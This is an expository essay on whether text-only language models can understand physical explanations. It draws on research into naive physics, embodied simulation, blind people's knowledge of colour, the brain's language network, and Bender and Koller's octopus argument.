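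In the late 1970s the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing down everyday knowledge of the physical world in formal logic. Smith reports that Hayes asked what a robot would have to know to find its way around a salad bar. It would have to avoid walls and people and also handle plates, tomatoes and lettuce, so it would need something like a general theory of solids and liquids. Textbook physics would be little help, because the calculations would take far too long and would not involve things like containers and obstacles. Hayes estimated that the theory would need between 10,000 and 100,000 predicates, or terms for properties and relations.

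Even the word "on" was difficult. Earlier programs for toy worlds of blocks had treated it mainly as a matter of geometry, but Hayes thought an adequate account had to connect it with support, gravity, friction, load and pressure, and connect those with one another. This makes premise 1 look too simple, because in such a theory no concept is the foundation for the others. Someone who grasps support grasps it together with weight, falling and blocking, so a listener needs the whole network. A sceptic can compare this network to Harnad's dictionary, but a large body of text might convey just this kind of network.

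Hayes's work gives the sceptics only limited support, because he hoped to give a robot naive physics in the form of axioms, without the years a child spends handling objects. Few researchers followed his plan, and nobody completed it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suspected that it could not succeed. He argued that a child who plays with solids and liquids for years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them skilfully, in which case there is no theory to write down. Smith answered that physics students also learn typical responses to typical problems, which does not show that physics has no theory. He added that people use their everyday physics even when they have no practical task to perform, and that motor skill alone could not explain how they understand language. Dreyfus's argument counts more against hand-written axioms than against neural networks, which also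 learn from many cases without an explicit theory. A text-only model, however, has only verbal cases to learn from.

Smith and Casati object to the AI version of naive physics for another reason. One textbook analyses "Calvin is in the living room" as the claim that the set of points Calvin occupies is a subset of the points that make up the room. People don't think of rooms this way, though the analysis may suit a computer. Smith and Casati want a theory that takes everyday things at face value and covers motivation and value as well as the usual topics of objects, events, stuffs and surfaces. Such a theory would have room for the drivers in Mitchell's example.

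### From shelves to companies

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract matters largely through physical ones. People say that prices rise, that theories need support, and that an argument with weak foundations collapses. Such phrases form systems that people reason with, so Lakoff and Johnson did not regard them as decoration. They traced the link between "more" and "up", for example, to seeing the level rise when someone fills a glass or adds to a pile. If they are right, a person who explains that a company collapsed because its debts were too heavy relies on some of the same concepts as the person with the shelf, and premise 2 applies to far more of language than it first seems to.

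A phrase's origin doesn't settle what a speaker needs to understand it today. Someone who hears that a bank has collapsed may think only of insolvency. Lakoff and Johnson could answer that the metaphors are still alive, since a listener immediately understands a new one, such as "that customer was the bracket holding the company up." But living metaphors also give a text-only model more to learn from. If people talk about companies and theories in the same patterns as they talk about shelves, their writing repeats those patterns many times. It also contains evidence of where the comparison fails, since people don't write about sweeping up the pieces of a collapsed company.

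How far abstract thought depends on the body is also disputed. Chalmers thinks that the current consensus in psychology is that some concepts involve sensory representations and others do not, and that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours concepts independent of any particular sense.

### Inborn or learned?

The claim that an explanation presupposes the concept of support could mean that the listener must have the concept, that the concept must have come from experience, or that it must consist partly of sensations, images or movements, such as the feel of a load in the arms. Hardly anyone denies that the listener must have the concept. People disagree about where it comes from and what it consists of, and evidence about one of these questions need not settle the other.

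Research on infants bears mainly on where concepts come from. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that people are born with core knowledge, a small set of expectations which includes that objects hold together, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the box than when it stopped against it, which the researchers took as a sign of surprise.

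Infants have seen a great deal by five months, so the result does not prove that the expectation is inborn. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's view that babies start with an incomplete understanding of objects that grows partly through experience. Later work by Baillargeon fits this view. At about three months, infants seem to expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform at all. At about six and a half months, they begin to expect it to fall if only its edge rests on the platform. So even if people are born knowing that solid things block one another, their grasp of support, which matters most in the shelf example, probably owes a good deal to experience. Berson and Feigenson, in *Core knowledge influences explanatory reasoning in children and infants*, connect this early knowledge with explanation. They showed preschoolers natural events along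 with surprising and unsurprising physical ones, to see whether knowledge of objects affected which explanations the children preferred.

If even some of naive physics is inborn, it is possible to have these concepts without personal experience of the physical world. Sceptics can reply that the learning happened through evolution. Smith cites the anthropologist Robin Horton, who argued that people could hardly have survived if their basic beliefs about everyday things did not match reality in at least some respects. But if the experience of ancestors counts, the sceptic has to explain why an infant can inherit its results through genes while a model cannot inherit them through text written by people with bodies. One possible explanation is that the infant goes on to apply its expectations to objects it sees and handles, while a text-only model can apply them only to more text. That difference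 is serious, but it concerns what a learner can do with a concept rather than where the concept came from.

At the end of her Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell recommends giving machines the basic principles that people have from birth, and testing their grasp of those principles before anything else. Her proposal also assumes that experience is not the only possible source of these principles, since otherwise there would be no point in trying to build them in.

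### When naive physics is wrong

If someone cuts the string of a pendulum at either end of its swing, the ball drops straight down because it is still for an instant. If they cut it at the lowest point, the ball flies forward in a curve. Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green found in 1981 that people often drew the ball's path incorrectly. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, describe a 2018 repeat of the test. People again drew very poor paths, some not even roughly the right shape, but they were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the ball.

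Smith admits that people make such mistakes, but he thinks the core of naive physics is true. This core consists of beliefs he takes to be common to all cultures, such as that there are lasting things that have qualities, change, and exist even when no one is looking at them. His way of separating the core from the errors can seem too convenient. He notes that many Americans have false ideas about how a thermostat works, but he counts as common sense only the idea that it is a box that controls the heat. The argument from explanation does not require naive physics to be true, though, because someone with mistaken beliefs about how things fall still has the concept of falling and can understand that the books fell.

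Science is a harder case for the sceptic. An engineer can explain the collapse by calculating that the stress in the wood was greater than its strength. Physicists explain the behaviour of electrons, for which everyday experience is a bad guide, and a listener can understand their explanations largely through the mathematics. A sceptic might answer that every scientist first learned about ordinary objects, and that physics grew out of common sense, as Ernst Mach tried to show in the work that Smith and Casati discuss. But how people arrived at physics doesn't show that a system with the mathematics would need the everyday concepts too.

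The bucket result is more useful to sceptics. If people predict motion better with their hands than in drawings, some of what they know may never get into text. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes a popular explanation of such skill, which is that people turn a scene into an internal model of objects in space and run it forward, rather like a computer game. Davis and colleagues think this accounts for at most a small part of physical reasoning. They point out that people make different errors in different tasks, even when the physical situation is the same, and infer that people use several mechanisms. It is then unclear which of these mechanisms a listener needs to understand an explanation. The people who drew the wrong paths would presumably have understood the sentence "The ball fell because someone cut the string."

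### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers challenges the idea that thought requires experience of the physical world. He imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses, awareness of its own body or even mental images. The philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case in the eleventh century. His floating man, created fully formed in empty space, sees and touches nothing but would still affirm his own existence.

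To Chalmers, it seems conceivable that a being without senses could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the body, action or the environment. He accepts that some thoughts depend on these things. But to rule out such a being, a sceptic must show that all thoughts do, and in his view the evidence for that is weak even in people. He allows that researchers could discover some hidden ingredient of human thought that requires senses, but he thinks a being that reasoned equally well without it would be on a par with a human thinker.

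He then gives his imaginary being the ability to receive and produce language, which would let it learn a great deal about the world from what people told it. He concludes that a lack of senses is not in itself a reason to deny that LLMs think or understand, though he does not claim that LLMs are beings of this kind.

Chalmers's exceptions to this general conclusion matter more for the argument from explanation than the conclusion itself. He grants that a being without senses could not fully have concepts such as red, loud or painful, or concepts of bodily actions such as walking. It might also lack the part of the concept of space that comes from perceiving it. It could still have a structural grasp of such things, meaning how they relate to one another and to everything else. Unlike arithmetic, explanations about shelves use concepts tied to space and bodily action. Support, pushing and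 blocking all involve things in space, and part of the idea of heaviness is how hard something is to lift. So Chalmers expects such a being to have a gap in the concepts that naive physics uses.

How much this gap matters depends on which part of a concept the explanation relies on. "Heavy" has a felt side, the strain in the arms, and a structural side, what heavy things do to shelves, scales and mattresses. To understand why the shelf collapsed, a listener needs the structural side. Someone who had never lifted anything would lack part of the concept, much as people blind from birth lack part of the concept of red, but could still work out that fewer books would have been safer. Whether anything connects that structure to actual shelves is a separate question, about reference, and having felt the strain would not settle it either.

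Some defenders of grounding no longer insist on a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) treats an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, predicts, understands causes and learns from experience. The paper argues that a digital agent could do all of this without a body, but would need grounding for everything except prediction, because LLMs predict language so well without grounding. If this is right, the experience in premise 3 need not be of solid objects. A model that writes a program, runs it and sees it fail would have experience of an environment, though that experience might not help it understand shelves.

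### Knowing what would happen next

Browning reaches the sceptical conclusion with an argument that barely depends on where concepts come from. In *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he discusses intentionality, the way a thought is about something. Following Immanuel Kant, he holds that a mind can have thoughts about an independent world only if it has basic concepts (such as space, time, object and cause), reasons logically, fits its beliefs into one coherent world, and is a single self that takes responsibility for its claims. Browning argues that LLMs do not meet these conditions.

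Browning's favourite evidence comes from a 2022 paper that asked a model how to get a couch onto a roof without using stairs or a pulley. One suggestion was to inflate the couch so that it floated up, and another was to lower it from the bed of a truck. Neither would work, but he sees a logic in them at the level of words, since people do inflate things to make them float, and lowering is the obvious alternative to raising.

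Kant thought that people need the concepts of object and cause to experience a world at all, so they could not have got them from experience. Browning can therefore do without premise 3, but his case then depends heavily on how well models deal with the physical world. In the 2026 interview, he says they are still "really messy" on such questions, though his main example is four years old and models have improved a great deal since. He also sets a high standard. He credits LLMs with understanding in the loose sense of competence with language, and many animals with part of what Kant required. For example, some crows that drop stones into water to raise food can use the trick in other situations, while others cannot. He thinks only people have all of what Kant required, but that anything that uses language as well as an LLM should have it too. A critic could accept that LLMs lack a responsible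 self and still hold that an LLM understands why a shelf collapsed.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a practical grasp that people acquire by using things, often with others. Describing a hammer as a handle with a metal head leaves out what makes it a hammer to people who have swung one or watched someone drive in nails. In the shelf example, understanding support would partly mean knowing where to put a bracket and when to stop adding books.

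Pafla and colleagues are mainly interested in how people understand AI systems, and one of their examples suggests that explanations can work even when the system has no body. A clinic uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. A patient needs at least 2 points. One older patient with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points while the blood test is pending and 2.5 when the result comes back raised, so the nurse can state exactly why the decision changed. A chatbot gives the same staff fluent reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla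 and colleagues argue that the score is explainable and the chatbot, used in this way, is not. Neither has a body, but the score helps because people can change one input and know what will follow.

The same standard suggests a version of the argument from explanation that can survive these objections. A sceptic can give up the claim that the concepts must come from a person's own experience, which core knowledge makes doubtful, and the claim that all thought needs senses, which has little evidence behind it. A text-only model plausibly lacks the felt side of concepts such as "heavy", but people rarely need that side to follow an explanation. A more damaging claim would be that text leaves out so much of naive physics that a model cannot work out what would happen to the shelf if someone removed a bracket. A model that could not do this would have missed the point of the explanation, however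 well it rephrased it. Whether models can do this is an empirical question that no argument about how people acquired their concepts can settle.

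## How much experience do people need to understand words?

Nobody can raise a child without senses to test whether concepts such as support or falling require experience of the physical world. But researchers have tested two predictions of the view that understanding rests on perception and action. The first is that people use their systems for seeing and moving when they read about an eagle or a kick. The second is that people who have always lacked a sense understand less of the language related to that sense.

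### Do readers simulate what they read?

In the late 1990s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people understand a sentence by partly re-creating what it would be like to see, hear or do what it describes. Psychologists call this embodied simulation. If people do this, they should imagine an upright pencil when they read "The pencil is in the cup" and a flat one when they read "The pencil is in the drawer", though neither sentence mentions the pencil's orientation.

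*Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) describes how Rolf Zwaan and his student Rob Stanfield tested this. People read a sentence, saw a picture of an object and pressed a key to show whether the sentence had mentioned the object. The object's position in the picture didn't affect the right answer, but people answered faster when it matched the position the sentence implied. Zwaan's group found the same for shape. After reading "The eagle was in the sky", people recognised an eagle with its wings stretched out faster than one with its wings folded. The psychologist Louise Connell found the opposite for colour. People who had read about a steak in a butcher's window responded faster to a brown steak than to a red one.

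Zwaan and Pecher repeated all three experiments online, twice each, with more than 150 people every time.

| Feature | Effect of a matching picture in the original studies | In the two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 44 ms faster | 33 and 38 ms faster |
| Shape | 64 ms faster | 57 and 70 ms faster |
| Colour | 154 and 138 ms slower | 157 and 85 ms faster |

The effects of orientation and shape held up, but the effect of colour changed direction. In earlier versions of the task, whether a picture matched was also a clue to the yes-or-no answer. In *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024) removed this clue and still found that people responded faster to matching colours.

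These experiments show that readers work out how the eagle's wings are positioned, but not that they do so by visually simulating the eagle. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that someone who stored the shape as an abstract fact would also be quicker to recognise a matching picture. They describe an experiment that used visual noise to make it harder for people to visualise. The noise did not reliably reduce the advantage of a matching shape, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on visual simulation.

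A well-known effect involving movement has failed to replicate. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. People started moving sooner when the direction matched the action in the sentence, such as towards the body after "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues tested a later version of the task in 18 laboratories with 1,278 people. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the average was essentially zero. Glenberg, Kaschak and Zwaan were among the researchers, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the result.

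Körner and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, reply that the average hides two clusters of results in almost every laboratory, one with the expected effect and one with its reverse. Unless someone can predict who will fall into which cluster, this is not evidence for simulation. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) points out that even a reliable effect might come from single phrases such as "to you" rather than from understanding the whole sentence.

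Brain scans provide another kind of evidence. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues found that reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex that overlapped with or lay next to those that move the mouth, arm or leg. Many later studies found similar activity, but Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues report in *What does it mean to understand language?* (2026) that some of these effects depend strongly on the task or context. Scans also can't show whether the activity contributes to understanding. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares the activity to exhaust fumes, which an engine produces but doesn't need in order to run.

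To find out whether simulation contributes to understanding, researchers have to disrupt it. Trott describes a 2005 study in which researchers applied magnetic pulses to the arm and leg areas of people's motor cortex. Pulses to the arm area made people respond faster to arm words than to leg words, and pulses to the leg area did the reverse. But people only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, which requires little understanding. Many studies have found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have trouble with action words, but Ostarek and Bottini cite a recent, carefully controlled study that found no such deficit.

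They consider the evidence for vision stronger. In one experiment, 205 people judged whether words named living things while also doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things that people know largely by sight, so simulation probably helps when the question is about how something looks. But this falls well short of showing that people need simulation. People born without hands understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else, though they have seen other people's hands, and one study found that their short-term memory for such actions was worse.

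Most of these experiments also use sentences about concrete things, such as eagles, pens and nails. In his second article, *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott cites a calculation by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word utterance has a 73% chance of including a word at least as abstract as "idea". It is unclear what a reader would simulate for such a word.

### What blind people know about looking and colour

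The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. He suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds were yellow might think "yellow" referred to their texture.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this view in 1985 with a study of Kelli, a four-year-old who had been blind from birth. When told to look, she held out her hands to examine something. When asked to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put it in her pocket. She knew that physical things had colours, which sighted people could perceive but she could not. Landau and Gleitman proposed that children learn verbs like "look" and "see" partly from grammar. For example, people say "look at" but not "see at", and "I see that it's raining" but not "I look that it's raining".

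In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) looked for finer differences by asking 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar verbs were in meaning. Each person rated 2,041 pairs, and another 266 sighted people provided a benchmark. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with the benchmark at 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of giving off light, the figures were 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished intense light ("blaze", "flash") from faint light ("glow", "twinkle"), and steady light from intermittent light.

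Bedny and colleagues considered whether the blind participants might have relied only on which words tend to occur together in other people's speech. They thought this unlikely, partly because blind people also use and define these words sensibly, and because sentences about seeing engage the same brain regions in blind and sighted people. The possibility matters to the debate about language models because a model could produce similar ratings this way.

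Ostarek and Bottini raise a different objection, that a blind person might understand "flash" or "stare" by connecting it with other senses. Sounds, like light, can be intense or faint, steady or intermittent, and staring involves muscular effort and attention. This is much harder with colour, because no sound or texture goes with being red.

Many blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Some reproduce the usual colour wheel almost exactly, while others make quite different judgments. *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, in The American Scholar, describes a 1978 study by Gloria Marmor in which blind participants said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from discussions of how to dress for sighted people.

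Blind and sighted people differ more over the colours of particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people described most consistently. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but can't reliably infer its colour.

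A later study by Judy Kim's group tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas were usually yellow, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also made similar judgments about invented objects that neither had seen, such as green gems used for power on an imaginary island. When the researchers asked why natural things have their colours, about a third of each group said that they just do. Others gave causes, which could be reasonable even when the colour was wrong. For example, Trott mentions blind participants who thought that polar bears were black to absorb heat.

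Ostarek and Bottini cite two brain-imaging studies that make it unlikely that blind people privately connect colours with other senses, as the blind man in Locke's example did when he thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In sighted people, a visual area that responds to colour represented how similar colours were, while in blind people, regions linked to language and abstract knowledge did so instead. This fits Chalmers's view that a thinker without senses could still have a structural grasp of colour.

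### Helen Keller and the other senses

Helen Keller is probably the most famous example of how much a person can learn through language. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, but she later earned a university degree and wrote several books. She learned much of what she knew about distant places and things from reading and from words that people spelled into her hand.

But her case is weak evidence about a learner with no senses, because she could touch, taste, smell and move. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller realised that the finger movements were a name for what she felt. This is a very clear example of what Harnad means by grounding. Keller had also been able to see and hear until her illness, and by her own account had already learned to say a version of "water".

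The studies of blind people have the same limitation. People can lack any one sense and still understand words, and Keller lacked two, but none of these cases shows that someone with no senses at all could understand them. Blind people also have bodies, people to ask, and whatever expectations about objects humans are born with.

Colour comes closest to a fair test, since blind people can't perceive it directly. But a blind person who hears that ripe tomatoes are red has held and eaten tomatoes. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people how many colours various objects were likely to have. A blind participant reasoned that a book of fairy tales would have many because colours catch children's attention. That answer depends on knowing about children and books, and probably on having encountered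 both. Blind people learning about colour are therefore like Harnad's decipherer, who already has some understanding to build on. Their success shows that language can extend understanding to things a person has never perceived, but not that it could provide the understanding they start with.

Hauptman and colleagues also gave the task to a text-only version of GPT-4, and its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. So text contains information about how colourful things are. GPT-4 justified one answer by referring to instruction manuals it had "seen", which is a good reason not to treat a model's explanations as reports of how it reached its answers.

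Even if people always relied on simulation to understand language, that would show only how people do it, and something built differently might do it another way.

### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

Casto and colleagues argue that the brain's language network achieves only shallow understanding, combining words into a rough meaning based on how people use language. The network consists of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. Deep understanding means building a mental model of the people, objects and places that a sentence describes, and connecting it with what the listener already knows. According to Casto and colleagues' exportation hypothesis, this requires the language network to pass information to other parts of the brain.

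The shallow meaning goes beyond the specific words, because the network responds similarly to paraphrases and to the same content in different languages. But it responds about as strongly to the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammatical but nonsensical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Severe damage to the network can also leave people's knowledge of the world intact. If the hypothesis is right, the language network may be enough to match "The shelf collapsed because the books were too heavy" with a paraphrase. A listener would also need the brain regions that deal with physical objects to work out what would have happened with half the books.

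Casto and colleagues review the evidence for several destinations.

| Where the information may go | Evidence that language engages it |
|---|---|
| Network for thinking about minds | Responds strongly to stories about what people believe, even if nobody asks a question about them; also responds to silent films that involve thoughts |
| Network for physical reasoning | Responds more to verbal problems about physical situations than to ones about social situations |
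| Areas for scenes and navigation | Preliminary signs of a response to paragraphs about places |
| Areas for movement | Activity for words such as "kick", but researchers disagree about when it occurs and whether it matters |
| Areas for seeing faces, places and motion | Respond when people deliberately imagine such things; unclear whether ordinary descriptions are enough |

The brain's language system may pass information to several other regions, but Casto and colleagues consider the evidence clear only for those used to think about other people's minds. One such region, near the back of the right side of the brain, responds strongly when a passage requires readers to work out what a character believes, but not when it poses a similar puzzle about a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. The evidence for other kinds of region is less clear because many older studies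 averaged scans across people. The exact position of these regions varies from person to person, so averaging can mix up neighbouring regions with different functions. Casto and colleagues want researchers to locate each region separately in every participant, and then check whether language raises its activity above the resting level.

They also cite studies that found no exportation, including one in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the brain areas for seeing motion. People may often manage with shallow understanding, for example when they exchange pleasantries with a receptionist. Casto and colleagues expect exportation to be more likely with longer passages and when the listener cares about the content, as when a doctor explains treatments for an illness the listener has just been diagnosed with. Even then, activity in the right region wouldn't prove deep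 understanding, since a person can try to build a mental model and fail.

More basically, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply a person has understood something. This makes it hard to test the claim that deep understanding requires exportation. If a person answered every question about the shelf correctly without any activity outside the language network, a defender of the claim could call that understanding shallow.

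Casto and colleagues compare the language network to early LLMs such as GPT-2. These models had a good command of the rules and patterns of a language (formal competence) but were much weaker at using language to do things in the world (functional competence), which draws on abilities such as reasoning. Some of the same researchers had introduced this distinction in earlier work. It explains how a system can write flawless sentences and still reason badly, but it does not imply that every text-only model must reason badly. Casto and colleagues note that larger models trained only on text can develop separate specialised parts for language and for other kinds of thinking without being designed to. They leave open whether a model needs additional components for deep understanding.

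The hypothesis therefore gives the grounding argument less support than it may seem to. The destination with the best evidence deals with other people's thoughts, which nobody can see or touch. Casto and colleagues also define deep understanding as building rich mental models, which may include perceptual and motor representations but don't have to. By that definition, a system that had never seen or lifted anything could understand why the shelf collapsed if it had built a good enough model of shelves and weights from text.

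## Can meaning be learned from the form of text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot, in principle, learn meaning, so a larger model or more text would not help. The people who wrote a model's training text have seen shelves, for example, and what they write depends partly on how shelves behave. In Bender and Koller's view, this indirect connection is not enough for a model that has never seen a shelf itself.

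### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on two definitions. The first is Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between expressions (E) and communicative intentions (I), which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. Intentions concern something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!", a bank account, or an imaginary world. Words also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, and listeners start from this to work out the intention. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat. Bender and Koller think a learner can't get either the standing meaning or the intention from form alone.

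Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. They accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from text labeled to show whether one sentence implies another, because the labels add information that plain text lacks. By the same standard, their argument applies to the pretraining of today's chatbots but not directly to the later stages of training.

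Under these definitions, text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so half of every pair is missing. This does not prove that meaning can't be learned from text, because learners often infer things that their data do not contain. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out that statistical models regularly recover hidden causes from their visible effects. Bender and Koller therefore also need to show that expressions give too few clues to intentions, and they use thought experiments to make this plausible.

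### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding patterns, and he learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself.

Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can convincingly reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. A will assume that a sensible person wrote the reply and find a meaning in it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so according to Bender and Koller he can't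 give a useful answer.

Two narrower examples don't require creative advice. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's output, and then has to work out the output of a new program. In the other, it gets large collections of English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, and argue that they are unfair because of what is missing from the training data.

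They also appeal to studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from a person who played with them, but not from television or audio recordings. Toddlers learn names more easily when an adult is paying attention to the same object. These studies only weakly support a claim about form, because television shows people and objects as well as supplying words. The children who watched it lacked interaction. Even if children need interaction, a very different kind of learner might not.

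### What "stochastic parrot" covers

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase describes a language model as a system that combines pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, but "without any reference to meaning". Gyges quotes those last words in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* in order to attack them.

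People have since applied the phrase "stochastic parrot" to AI in general. Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Quanta Magazine column) rejected that use in a March 2026 article, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She explains that the phrase was meant to name an error in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a model that produces it is intelligent.

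That is an error, but pointing it out doesn't show that models lack understanding, because fluency could be poor evidence of understanding even in a system that does understand. The 2021 wording makes the stronger claim that the model works without reference to meaning, which needs its own argument, such as the one about the octopus. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) adds that the phrase described models trained to predict text, when further training was still in its early stages. This restricts the phrase much as Bender and Koller's definition restricts their argument.

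### Traces of meaning in text

The most direct reply to Bender and Koller is that people write to tell each other things, usually things they believe, so text is not a random sample of possible strings. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that the way sentences occur together is evidence about what they mean. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is much more likely to continue with "One is orange" than with "I don't have a cat." A model that predicts such continuations well has to be sensitive to which sentences contradict each other, even without being given a definition of contradiction.

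Real text also contains worked examples. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result, with lines such as `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. A model that has read as far as the comma has to predict "49", which means working out what the function returns. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Michael replies that the lines are easy to recognise by their form, and that a model encounters them anyway when predicting text. Programs contain less obvious clues too. They usually access the fifth item of a list only if the list has at least five items, so the way they use numbers gives evidence of how numbers behave. Michael also warns that because programmers choose which cases to test, a model could mistake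 their habits for the rules of the language.

Michael considers what such clues could achieve together with a little direct experience. He imagines that the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from strong to washed-out, but doesn't know what any of these words refer to. The octopus then comes ashore, and A shows him examples of light, dark, warm and so on. He can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael thinks the octopus learned the word partly from the messages and partly from the examples on land.

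Harnad would say that the octopus learned no meaning until he came ashore. Under either description, he has the same abilities at each stage. Underwater he can't pick out a lavender object, so Bender and Koller are right that he lacks something, though it may be small. Xie and Alanwar (2026) make a similar distinction in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They think a model can learn from text how words relate to one another, but has to infer from those relations what people get through their senses.

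### Predictions that later models have overtaken

Bender and Koller tested OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in the octopus's place. One of its answers to the plea about the bear was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

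That prediction failed within months. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen put similar questions to GPT-3, which at the time was also trained only to predict text. It got the arithmetic right and, after careful rewording of the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Current models do both without such rewording, and they can often predict a short program's output without running it. GPT-3's arithmetic is a clear counterexample to Bender and Koller's prediction, but the success of current models is weaker evidence against them because these models' training goes beyond predicting strings.

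The bear example is less clear. Michael suspects that GPT-3 was roughly recalling published advice on wildlife, whereas the thought experiment involved a situation the octopus had never come across. However, the octopus is a poor stand-in for an LLM, because it has read only the messages of two people who never mentioned bears, while an LLM is trained on what many people have written about bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text doesn't matter because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But the range of subjects may matter a great deal.

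GPT-2's failures were also weak evidence. A model trained on text predicts what people would write, which often differs from what is true. People mention blue bananas more readily than yellow ones because there is more to say about blue ones. When a researcher gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", its top prediction was "robin". This may mean that BERT had not learned about robins, or only that its training had not rewarded truthful completions.

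Bender and Koller can answer any list of successes by arguing that a long enough conversation would eventually expose a system that has not learned meaning. People constantly have new things to say, so such a system would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it could learn general rules instead, just as a system that has learned how to add does not need to store every sum. The word "eventually" also makes the claim very hard to refute, since any success can be followed by another test.

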